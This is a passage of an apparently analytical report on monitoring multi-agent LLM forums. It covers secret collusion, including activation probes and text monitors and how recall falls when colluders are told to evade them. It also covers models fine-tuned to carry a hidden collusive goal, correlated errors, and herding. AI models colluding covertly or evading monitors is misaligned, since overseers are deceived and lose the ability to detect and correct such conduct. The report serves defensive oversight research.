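The best probe appears to solve this problem, since it kept 70% recall at a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. Combined with the subset scan, it also identified the exact group of colluders, while the better model judge's lists overlapped with the true group by only 29% (names on both lists as a share of names on either). For raising alarms, however, the simple highest-score rule did better than the scan, with 86% recall against 76%. A convener could use the highest score to decide whether to raise an alarm and the scan to decide whom to examine.

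### Instruction and decision

Mohsin and Rahman found three errors in how researchers had tested collusion monitors. One is scoring a session after the vote, when the monitor can read the result. The rule that checks only the votes relied on that result. Model judges have a milder form of the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. NARCBench scored its committees after the vote. It also discarded runs in which the two colluders did not both vote for their target, which helped cut the 50 collusion runs to 36, although a convener would want to know about failed attempts too.

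The second error explains most of the near-perfect scores. In NARCBench, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest participant had. That instruction is part of the model's input, so it affects the activations whatever the participant then does. A monitor could get a perfect score just by detecting the instruction.

Comparing colluders with participants who refused to collude can show whether a detector responds to collusion itself. A probe built with NARCBench's method did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags participants whose activations differ from normal ones. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

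Their own best probe was trained with refusers among the honest examples, and it separated refusers from colluders perfectly. But a refuser's prompt also contained the extra sentence about not going along, and the probe might have learned to recognise that sentence. So they deleted the instruction and the private messages from the input and scored the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats on code review and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. With the instruction in place, the probe also flagged 59% of the sessions in which instructed participants neither made a private deal nor voted for the target.

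Deleting text gives a probe input unlike anything in its training, and that alone could lower its score. It probably does not explain the whole drop, because another of their probes, the decision probe, held up better under the same treatment. They trained the decision probe on sessions in which every special participant got the same instruction and was told the choice was its own. The participant joined the scheme in 1,802 cases and refused in 560. Since both groups had read the same words, the probe could not tell them apart by detecting the instruction. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93 before the deletion and 0.73 after.

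The decision probe is closer to what a convener wants, but with 45% recall it misses more than half of attempts. Most of its worst false alarms came from participants that coordinated privately for honest reasons. More training examples did not help, so Mohsin and Rahman think the probe is limited by how strong the signal is in a model of this size and by the honest examples they compare it with.

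How much the second error matters depends on what the convener can see. The city agency can read its participants' prompts itself, so a probe that detects instructions is more useful for those that arrive another way, such as inside a bid document. The probe may also help if training has given the model a collusive goal.

To test that last case, Mohsin and Rahman retrained copies of their model on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed. In a pilot, these copies voted for the target 96% of the time, while the original model never did. The best probe distinguished them from copies trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold from the main benchmark, it flagged every session with a collusive goal in the weights, but also 21% of the sessions with honestly trained copies and 28% of those with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms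 but caught only 14% of the collusive sessions. The test covered only ten scenarios, and a probe might be responding to traces of the training text instead of a goal. The result is still some of the more encouraging evidence for probes, because a convener who read every prompt would have found no instruction to collude.

Recall also fell when participants knew about the monitor. A version of the best probe caught 87% of attempts normally, 71% when the prompts warned everyone that a monitor was reading their internals, and 55% when the prompts also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Nobody had trained these participants to evade a probe, and doing so would make the test harder.

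### What the transcript leaves out

The third error is to conclude from the table that text monitors lag behind probes because they read badly, and that a cleverer one would catch up. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, and on code review the figure was 52%. In those attempts, even a cleverer text monitor would have had no public argument to find.

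To get these figures, Mohsin and Rahman had a separate model label which option each message supported. As a check, three people labelled 60 of the messages, and their majority label matched the model's on 97%. The researchers then gave a classifier every participant's public position in every round, how positions changed, and how many participants backed the target. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of committee attempts and 36% of code-review attempts.

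The 5% figure limits only what a monitor can learn from positions, though they treat it as an upper limit for any reader of the public record. Their own word-count classifier caught 20% of committee attempts and the better model judge caught 25%, so tone, hedging and choice of evidence evidently add something, though not enough to match the best probe. That remaining gap is partly a difference in access, because the probe gets much of its advantage from an instruction that never appears in the transcript.

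Silent attempts also tend to fail. Only 19% of the successful committee attempts were silent, or about 78 of 412. When collusion changes the result, a convener with only a transcript is therefore more likely to have some evidence of it. The convener still has to tell a colluder's argument from an honest one, which is difficult. In one session, a committee had to decide whether a state should fix security holes in its voting software before an election or accept the vendor's assurances. Two participants had agreed in private to back the vendor. One participant's public message reads like an independent technical opinion, and only the private channel shows the agreement.

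A transcript can also make collusion look more effective than it was. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied groups of models that share a task, such as allocating work or transferring hospital patients. They gave some pairs a secret channel without instructing them to collude, and most of the models tested showed some tendency to collude through it. They also found "collusion on paper", in which models plan to collude in text but often do not act on the plan. Neither the conversation nor the actions alone revealed every kind of collusion.

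They measure collusive action by the loss it causes, which is how much worse the group does on its official objective than it would have done under normal operation. Suppose bid A scores 82 points on the city's published criteria and bid B scores 74. If forums without a private channel recommend A and this one recommends B, the loss is eight points. An honest mistake could cause the same loss, so a convener would need other evidence. The convener would also need an official score it trusts, and a city that had one for each bid might not need a forum.

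Nakamura and colleagues' method also lets an auditor ask what would have happened if only the suspects had acted differently. For a forum, the simplest version is to recount the vote without them. If the vote was three to two for B and both suspects backed B, the other participants favour A by two to one. But if the suspects had already persuaded everybody else, the vote might be five to nil for B, and B would still win the recount three to nil. A recount removes the suspects' votes but not the effect of what they said, so the city would have to compare the recount with the blind first answers.

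How well a model judge assesses a transcript also depends on what it is looking for. Rose and colleagues gave judges the public talk from 20 compromised and 20 uncompromised blackjack sessions.

| Judge | What it was told | Compromised sessions flagged | Sound sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing specific | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | The threat and how it might work | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
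| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing specific | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The threat and how it might work | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of this kind of collusion | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The stronger model made no errors when it had seen examples of the same kind of collusion, but without any guidance it flagged everything, which made it useless. A convener will rarely know in advance what form collusion will take, so the 11 out of 20 is probably the more realistic figure. Even the lack of false alarms in sound sessions is weak evidence, because a judge with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would get through 20 sound sessions without a false alarm about 12% of the time.

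### Collusion that nobody ordered

For almost all of these results, researchers either told the participants to collude or trained them on the replies of others that had been told to. A convener may worry more about collusion that develops by itself, and the evidence on that conflicts.

Mohsin and Rahman applied their best probe to sessions released by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which models had begun to collude without being told to. The probe did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because the models discussed their collusion openly.

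Rose and colleagues rebuilt an environment from the same team and reported nearly the opposite. In their version, two models check each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault stops them from sending enough information for a proper check, and sometimes they approve the work anyway. The researchers counted collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. Using a model as a judge, they found that the participants had put it into words in only two of them. Probes from the NARCBench committees did poorly here too. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five were at chance.

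The two teams may have looked at different things. Mohsin and Rahman used the original sessions, while Rose and colleagues generated new ones and searched the models' justifications and later reflections for stated collusion. Rose and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether their models colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. If it was poor judgement, the models would have had no agreement to state, and the case would be closer to tacit coordination.

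Whatever explains the difference, neither study supports relying on a probe alone. A convener that installed an expensive activation monitor and stopped reading the transcript could miss participants discussing their plans in plain words. Mohsin and Rahman's word counter cost almost nothing to run, so conveners have little excuse for leaving out a similar check.

### What conveners can reasonably do

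The following steps are suggestions, based on this research, about what reasonable care might include. They are not existing legal requirements.

A convener with only transcripts, such as the city agency, cannot reasonably promise to catch most secret collusion. The best text monitor in Mohsin and Rahman's committee test missed three in four attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the agency ran a similar monitor and it missed a hidden deal, the miss alone would be poor evidence that the agency had been careless.

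The agency's best protection is its control over the forum. It can refuse to give participants a private channel, or log the channel and read it, since the deals in these experiments were visible there. It can also check every prompt for instructions it did not write. These steps don't need a monitor, but they would not find a message hidden in ordinary-looking public text or a goal in a model's weights.

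A text monitor is still worth running after each round, because even a recall of 25% is better than nothing when the monitor costs little to run. The agency should first test it, before the vote, on staged sessions that include compromised ones, sound ones, and sound ones that resemble collusion. Even a small test may reveal that the agency's judge flags everything, as the unguided Claude judge did. When the agency reports the result to the panel, it can say which checks it ran, but it should not say that the transcript shows there was no collusion.

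Some conveners could get help from the models' developers. Rose and colleagues point out that a developer can run probes on its own models even when its customers cannot. The city could ask for this in its contracts, but its five participants come from three developers, so no developer would have scores for the whole group. A subset scan needs comparable scores for every participant. Mohsin and Rahman ran each session with copies of a single model, so their results do not establish whether scores from different models can be compared.

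A convener that runs openly published models on its own machines can reasonably be expected to do more. It can score every participant's activations after every round, which would probably help a lot if an instruction reached a participant unseen. Mohsin and Rahman's live version caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, usually in the same round that the instruction arrived, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The convener should set the threshold using honest sessions from its own forum and reset it whenever it changes the models, the prompts or the type of question. It should also keep a text monitor running.

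The convener also has to be careful about what it infers from an alarm. The participant may have received an instruction to collude and refused it, and the rarer collusion is, the larger the share of alarms that will be false. A convener with full access can check the participant's prompt, private messages and documents for an instruction, then check whether the participant acted on it. If it finds no instruction, possible explanations include a goal in the model's weights and a false alarm. Rerunning the question with a different model in that participant's place may help distinguish the two.

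## Detecting tacit coordination between models

Tacit coordination leaves no secret instruction or private message to find. If all five of the city's participants overlook the same flaw in bid B's guarantee, nothing in the transcript will look wrong. A convener can find this kind of failure only by comparing answers across many cases, and can do much of that before the forum opens.

### Why models answer alike

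Models trained on much of the same public text can pick up the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer. They can also agree because one of several defensible answers is the most obvious. Game theorists call such an answer a focal point, or Schelling point. For example, five models might all pick the cheaper of two equally good bids. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that versions of a single model are especially likely to settle on the same focal point.

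Models can also favour output that resembles their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models marking other models' exam answers overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer. This doesn't require any intent to favour them, because a marker that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model. A forum participant might accept a faulty argument for the same reason.

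Finally, participants that remember earlier sessions can adapt to one another, as agents do in the pricing experiments described below.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The 60% rate of shared wrong answers cited in the first section comes from Kim and colleagues' analysis of 71 models on multiple-choice questions, where chance would produce 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, and chance would produce 13%. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about seven percentage points in the larger set and two in the smaller one. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for the developer. A convener that picks the best model from each of five developers may therefore get less independence than it expects.

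In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then simulated how the panel would have done if its members had erred independently.

| Result | If errors were independent | Observed |
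|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority vote | About 94% | 72.0% |
| Items that all nine got wrong | Fewer than 1 | 51 |
| Error rate when all nine agreed | About 0.02% | 9.1% |

The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. Using models from several developers didn't help much either. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers.

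Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with a narrow human majority, but the errors remained strongly correlated on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Forecasts, which can be checked against events, show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Developers have since released stronger models, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect those to be more independent.

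### A test on old cases

The city agency can test its own panel. Suppose it collects 250 old tenders, each with two bids, for which it now knows the better bid. It gives every tender to each participant separately and stores the blind answers. The first two participants each get 50 tenders wrong, an error rate of 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 20% of 20% of the tenders, which is 10. The agency compares this with what happened:

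| Outcome for the pair | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 160 | 184 |
| One right, one wrong | 80 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 34 |

The correlation is the excess share of joint errors divided by the largest excess possible at these error rates:

(34/250 − 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.096 ÷ 0.16 = 0.6

For two participants with different error rates, p and q, the divisor is √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). The agency repeats the calculation for all ten pairs and takes the average, which we suppose is also 0.6.

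It can then work out how many independent voters the panel is worth. Averaging n independent votes reduces their variance to 1/n of a single vote's variance. If the votes have an average correlation of r, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of voters is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the city's panel, the effective number is 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding five more participants with the same correlation would raise it only to 1.6, and no number of them could raise it above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would raise the original five's effective number to 2.8. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 and an effective number of 2.2.

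The effective number doesn't by itself determine how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows this with a simple model in which everyone copies one answer with probability r and otherwise votes independently. If r is 0.6 and each of five participants is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 86% of the time, compared with 94% if they always vote independently. A unanimous vote is right 84% of the time, compared with 99.9% if they always vote independently, so five matching answers are barely better evidence than one. Other voting patterns with the same correlation would give different figures.

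The agency could easily get this test wrong by measuring agreement instead of shared errors. Two excellent models agree often because both are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that confusing agreement with shared errors can make an accurate model look highly correlated. This problem may have affected *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), which treats five models as equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. The calculation appears to use the models' votes, so it would count their correct agreement as dependence.

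Hard cases can also produce shared errors. To check for this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which human annotators had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explained little of the overlap.

The main practical obstacle is finding enough cases. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items. An agency with 50 tenders a year would need four years to collect that many, and it might never learn whether a losing bid would have been better. It could instead plant flaws in old bids and count how often participants miss the same ones, though this tests only for flaws the agency thinks of. Even a good test describes the panel and not a particular session, so it can give the agency reason to put less weight on a five-to-nil vote but can't show whether that vote was wrong.

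### Pricing agents that act in step

The best experimental evidence that models can learn to coordinate without messages comes from simulated markets. By 2020, economists had shown that simple learning programs could keep prices high without communicating, and researchers have since repeated the experiments with language models.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly set prices for competing sellers. They prompted "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to focus on the present.

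| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and information weakened coordination between the models, but differences in size didn't. The larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one to follow.

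*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used low-cost models from four developers. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times. The agents saw the prices from the last 20 rounds and could write themselves short notes. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 100 is monopoly profit, all-Claude markets reached 79, all-Gemini markets 72 and all-DeepSeek markets 24. All-GPT markets showed no gain because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

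Mixing the models didn't reliably reduce coordination. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of their component models, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one agent from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Testing each model with copies of itself would not have predicted these results.

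Unlike the agents in these markets, the city's participants earn no profits and have no rival to punish, so the experiments don't show that they would coordinate on a bid. The experiments are more relevant to forums whose participants represent parties with their own interests, or remember earlier sessions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier evidence that pricing agents avoid price cuts partly because they anticipate retaliation. A forum participant with a record of past exchanges might similarly stop criticising another that always criticises it back.

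The agency can avoid much of this risk by starting every forum with fresh copies that have no notes from earlier ones. It should also revise its prompts carefully. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), pricing agents shared a prompt that the researchers' procedure refined over repeated rounds. If the agency keeps whichever wording produces the quickest consensus, it could be training its forum to coordinate even though no participant remembers earlier forums.

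### Looking across many forums

Competition authorities use screens, which are statistical checks for suspicious patterns in prices or bids, to look for cartels. Screens help investigators decide where to look but don't prove collusion. One useful screen for a forum measures stable mutual support, or how often two participants take the same side or defend each other's claims.

The result means little without the right baseline. Suppose the second and fourth participants gave the same blind first answer in 36 of the last 40 forums. If they were independent and each was right 80% of the time, the agency would expect about 27 matches, so 36 would look suspicious. But with the error correlation of 0.6 from the earlier test, it would expect about 35, so the 36 matches reveal nothing new.

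Support that appears only during the discussion needs separate treatment because it may be herding, the subject of the next section. If one participant keeps defending another's claims, the agency can rerun some sessions with the names hidden or with one of the models replaced. Idowu and colleagues recommend such replays, along with random audits that agents cannot anticipate.

A second type of screen is based on results. COLOSSEUM, by Nakamura and colleagues, measured both the group's joint loss and whether a suspected pair did better than everyone else. It calculated each agent's regret, which is how many more points the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. Subtracting the pair's average regret from the others' average gives the pair's "coalition advantage". If the pair's regrets are 1 and 1 and the others' are 4, 5 and 6, the advantage is 5 − 1 = 4.

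With a private channel but no instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models tested, but a judge model's collusion rating of the conversations rose by at least one point out of five for only two. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this as a sign of hidden collusion, but the evidence is weak, because 19 coin tosses would give 11 or more heads about one time in three. With an instruction to favour the pair, each measure rose for 15 of the 19 models.

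The audit also had advantages that a convener would lack. The researchers knew which pair to examine, and most of their teams used a single model. The lighting forum also awards no points to individual participants, so the agency could measure only the joint loss. It could compare the average loss when two participants agree with the average when they differ. The agency could not tell from a large gap whether they were colluding or just making the same mistakes, but the gap would be a good reason to review their votes.

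### Methods from cartel enforcement

Idowu and colleagues sort the methods people use against collusion into five groups and propose an equivalent of each for AI systems. The last column applies them to the city's forum.

| Method | Version for AI agents | In the city's forum |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower scores, fewer permissions or exclusion | Remove a participant |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Reward the first agent to report a scheme | Ask each participant privately about the others |
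| Monitoring and auditing | Keep full logs, screen them and replay sessions | Compare blind answers across forums |
| Market design | Restrict communication, vary the models and hide identities | Hold blind votes and hide which model wrote each message |
| Governance | Separate those who run the system from those who oversee it | Have a different team set the alarm thresholds |

The paper is conceptual and doesn't test these methods together. Sanctions and leniency don't suit tacit coordination well because they work by changing the incentives of someone who knows about a scheme. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that agents may coordinate without representing it as coordination. A participant that overlooks the flaw in the guarantee has nothing to confess. Removing that participant may still help, but only if its replacement makes different mistakes. Market design is more promising, although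 Lee's results cast doubt on the advice to vary the models without testing the mixture.

All five methods face what Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem, which is that useful cooperation and harmful collusion can look alike. Suppose one participant usually checks the prices and another the guarantees, and each relies on the other's findings. A screen for mutual support would flag them, but they may just be dividing the work well. The advice might get worse if the agency made them stop, but if it ignored every such pattern, it could miss a pair that always accepts the same bad argument.

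Idowu and colleagues think the answer depends on the setting and requires a baseline for normal behaviour, which new applications often lack. A forum's convener is better placed than most to establish one, because blind first answers record what each participant would have said alone. The convener can also check whether the pair's support for each other leads to better decisions on cases with known answers. Without such cases, the convener cannot reliably tell good teamwork from a shared blind spot.

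### Parallel conduct and agreement

Competition law bans rivals from agreeing to raise prices but usually permits parallel conduct, where each watches the others and raises its prices independently. In the European Union, the ban also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of a full agreement but involve some contact or mutual understanding.

The law has good reasons to treat agreeing on prices differently from matching them. The owner of a petrol station can see the price across the road, and matching it may be ordinary business sense. A law against matching would require her to ignore what she sees, and a court would struggle to say what price she should have charged. An agreement is a definite act, so the law can prohibit and punish it.

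Shared software makes it harder to tell lawful coordination from unlawful coordination. In *Eturas* (2016), a booking system capped the discounts that travel agents could offer. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the EU's Court of Justice held that the travel agents could be liable if they knew of the cap and had not publicly distanced themselves from it. But the firm thinks existing rules may not cover AI agents that learn to coordinate without direct contact, and it cites similar doubts that the UK's competition authority expressed in 2021. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) avoids the word "collusion" for the high prices in its own experiments because of the word's legal meaning.

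A convener that wants independent advice has little reason to adopt this line. Replacing a model isn't a punishment, so the city doesn't need to prove wrongdoing first. If five participants miss the same flaw because of similarities in their training, the panel of officials gets advice as poor as if the five had agreed to hide it. The agency should act on strong evidence of dependence between participants, whatever the cause.

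The cause still matters when the agency chooses a remedy. Closing a private channel can stop an agreement but won't correct a shared mistake. The legal distinction also matters if participants act for competing businesses, and a later section considers who could then be liable.

### What selection can prevent

A convener can reduce shared errors before the forum opens, but choosing one model per developer isn't enough. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven developers, the effective number of voters fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

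Testing combinations of models works better than ranking them one by one. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models counted as only about two voters. Starting with the five or seven most accurate models and replacing at most two raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%, and raised accuracy slightly. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, so an agency that took the top five would not have chosen them.

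Other problems appear only once the forum is in use. A developer may update a model under the same name, or a new type of contract may expose a mistake that the old tenders didn't reveal. Participants that keep notes may adapt to one another over many sessions. The agency should therefore repeat the test after any change of model, prompt or type of question, and add each forum's blind answers to its records once it learns how the contract turned out.

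## Detecting herding and sycophantic agreement

Participants that would have made different mistakes alone can end up making the same one after reading each other's answers. A participant that switches bids during the city's forum may have seen better evidence, followed the others, or been about to change its answer anyway.

### Why sensible voters follow one another

Voters can herd without being weak or timid. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) analyses people who decide one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. Copying is rational for each of them, because the earlier people may know something useful. But the group does worse than it could, because people stop using their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies the same problem through informational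 cascades, which occur when a person does best to copy the previous one whatever their own information suggests.

Suppose the city's five participants vote publicly, one at a time, without giving reasons. At the outset, bids A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Each participant has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and it votes for its own favourite if the evidence is tied. The first two vote for A, but the third participant's impression favours B. It can infer that two impressions favour A and one favours B, so the odds on A are:

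(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3

A is therefore 70% likely to be the better bid, and the third participant should vote for it. Since the third would have voted for A whatever its own impression was, the fourth participant learns nothing from that vote. The fourth is then in the same position as the third, and so is the fifth. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of this research, a lead of two votes is enough to start a cascade in this kind of model.

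The table compares this procedure with a secret ballot, using the same assumptions.

| | Secret ballot | Public votes in turn |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 84% | 82% |
| The vote is unanimous | 17% | 58% |
| A unanimous vote is right | 99% | 84% |

Voting in turn barely reduces the accuracy of a group of five. It does more harm by making unanimous votes common and much less reliable.

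A real forum has a partial defence, because its participants post reasons as well as votes. This defence works only if the third participant checks the evidence given by the first two.

### What a tendency to agree adds

In a cascade, voters follow others because they treat the others' votes as evidence. Language models may also switch votes because their training rewarded agreement. Developers commonly tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours replies that human raters like, and raters often like replies that agree with them.

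Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its job in the debate. They had groups of two or three agents, running on the mid-sized open models Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, discuss multiple-choice questions over five rounds, and used three measures.

| Measure | What it captures |
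|---|---|
| Disagreement collapse rate | Among discussions that began with a disagreement and at least one right answer, the share that did not end with everyone right |
| Negative agreement rate | How often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement |
| Sycophancy score | Another model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how far an agent echoes the others instead of reasoning for itself |

Without a judge, the collapse rate was 55% to 86% in pairs and 27% to 52% in trios. Adding a judge model to the pairs reduced it to between 36% and 46%. On commonsense questions, the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score correlated at 0.90, which Yao and colleagues interpret as a sign that agents drop right answers through superficial agreement. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model that scored sycophancy had read the discussion, so an agent that switched to another's answer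 would tend to score highly on both measures. The experiment also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers privately.

The role of training is disputed too. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports the same weakness in models from four families before they had any RLHF. If that is right, a convener can't expect to avoid the problem by choosing a less agreeable model, and would have to check for herding anyway.

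The first two measures require an answer key. The city can use them on old tenders, but during a live forum it doesn't know which participants are abandoning a correct answer.

### How often answers change anyway

To tell whether discussion changed an answer, a convener needs to know how often the model changes its answers without discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The copies separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,048. The researchers had complete records for 1,040 of these, giving them 5,200 answers to follow.

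Each copy then answered again under three conditions. In the first, it saw only its own earlier answer. In the second, it also saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well. Each copy kept its own first answer as the starting point in all three conditions, so the first condition is a control for the other two.

With no input from the others, 1,923 answers (37%) changed. Of the 3,277 that stayed the same, 960 (29.3%) moved to another copy's answer when the copy saw the others' answers without reasons. Another 487 moved only when the copy saw the reasoning.

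| What the change followed | Corrected an error | Created an error | Moved between wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reconsideration | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning too | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Private reconsideration had the best ratio of corrections to new errors. The last row includes only copies that had already resisted the bare answers, so its poor result isn't a fair test of shared reasoning in general.

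When copies saw the others' answers, they changed 2,436 of their own. In 55% of those cases, the copy also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, so a study without this control would have attributed far too many of the changes to the other copies' influence.

Discussion did not improve the group's decisions more than private reconsideration did. Over 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time on first answers and 77.35% after private reconsideration. It was also right 77.35% of the time after discussion with full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Compared with private reconsideration, discussion corrected the majority vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

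One reason is that there was often no right answer to adopt. Among copies that were wrong and stuck to their answer in private, 49% had no peer with the right one. In another test, Hao and colleagues chose the answers of four peers. Copies that began with a wrong answer ended up right 6% of the time when no peer was right, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. Discussion therefore spreads a right answer well when several participants already have it, but a lone participant that spots the flaw in a bid may not persuade the rest just by stating its answer.

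Other models behaved very differently on the same 4,900 questions.

| Model | Disputed questions | Answers that changed in private | Steady answers that moved to a peer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74% | 39% |

Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers after seeing its peers' answers (48%) than it did alone. For both of the newer models, corrections and new errors were almost equal, at 40 and 39 for DeepSeek and 39 and 37 for Qwen. A convener can't use one model's rate of private changes for another, so the city, with participants from three developers, would need a separate rate for each.

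### When discussion loses the right answer

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small model discuss hard arithmetic and exam questions for three rounds each. In one control, the copies reconsidered privately, and in another they read reasoning about unrelated problems. The researchers identify three ways discussion fails.

The first problem to detect is sycophantic conformity. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that when copies of Qwen2.5-7B discussed exam questions, their average agreement rose to 90%, compared with 82% in private, but their accuracy was 61%, compared with 67%. Copies also adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time. That figure seems to include copies that already held that answer, since agreement was 87% before they had read anything, so the comparison with the private control is better evidence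 of conformity.

The second failure, contextual fragility, is almost the opposite of herding. When copies of Ministral-3-8B discussed arithmetic, those with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. The team's accuracy was 21%, compared with 48% in private and 31% with the unrelated text. Agreement also fell, from 55% in private to 42% in discussion, apparently because the extra text confused the model. A monitor that looked only for growing agreement would therefore have missed the worst result in the study.

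In the third failure, consensus collapse, some copies still have the right answer at the end but are outvoted. For Ministral on arithmetic, at least one copy was right on 53% of problems, 32 percentage points more than the vote. But this gap is a poor measure of the harm from discussion. On the exam questions, the gap was larger for all three models when copies answered privately, and discussion narrowed it partly by eliminating right answers that only a minority held.

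Keeping the first answers would have helped. In 100 arithmetic cases, Ministral's team was right after private reconsideration and wrong after discussion. At least one first answer was right in 96 of those cases, and most of the first answers were right in 56.

These teams all consisted of copies of one model. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, also mixed models of different ability (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B). They compared the majority votes of ten trios before and after two rounds of discussion. On commonsense questions, all ten trios did worse after discussion. On general exam questions, seven did worse, and one trio with two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics, six did better. Some of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

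Agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and agents that had resisted changing their answers in the first round resisted less in the second. Wynn and colleagues had no control in which agents answered again privately, so some of those answers might have changed anyway.

In Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiments, discussion helped mixed groups but not copies of one model. The copies could also reconsider their answers, so reconsideration alone probably doesn't explain the mixed groups' gains. Wynn and colleagues' results may have differed because their weakest model was so far behind the others. Variety in the panel doesn't guarantee that discussion will help. The city can test its own panel by comparing discussion with private reconsideration on old tenders.

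Newer models may be harder to sway. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes 13 experiments in which models recommended songs after seeing which were popular. Models generally herded more than people had in a similar experiment, although the people heard the songs and the models only read the lyrics. More capable models and those that reason at length herded less, but they did not reliably recover from a bad start.

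### A check after each round

The city could use this research design to monitor a forum while it runs. None of these studies tested it for that purpose, so the procedure below is a proposal, and its recall and false-alarm rate are unknown.

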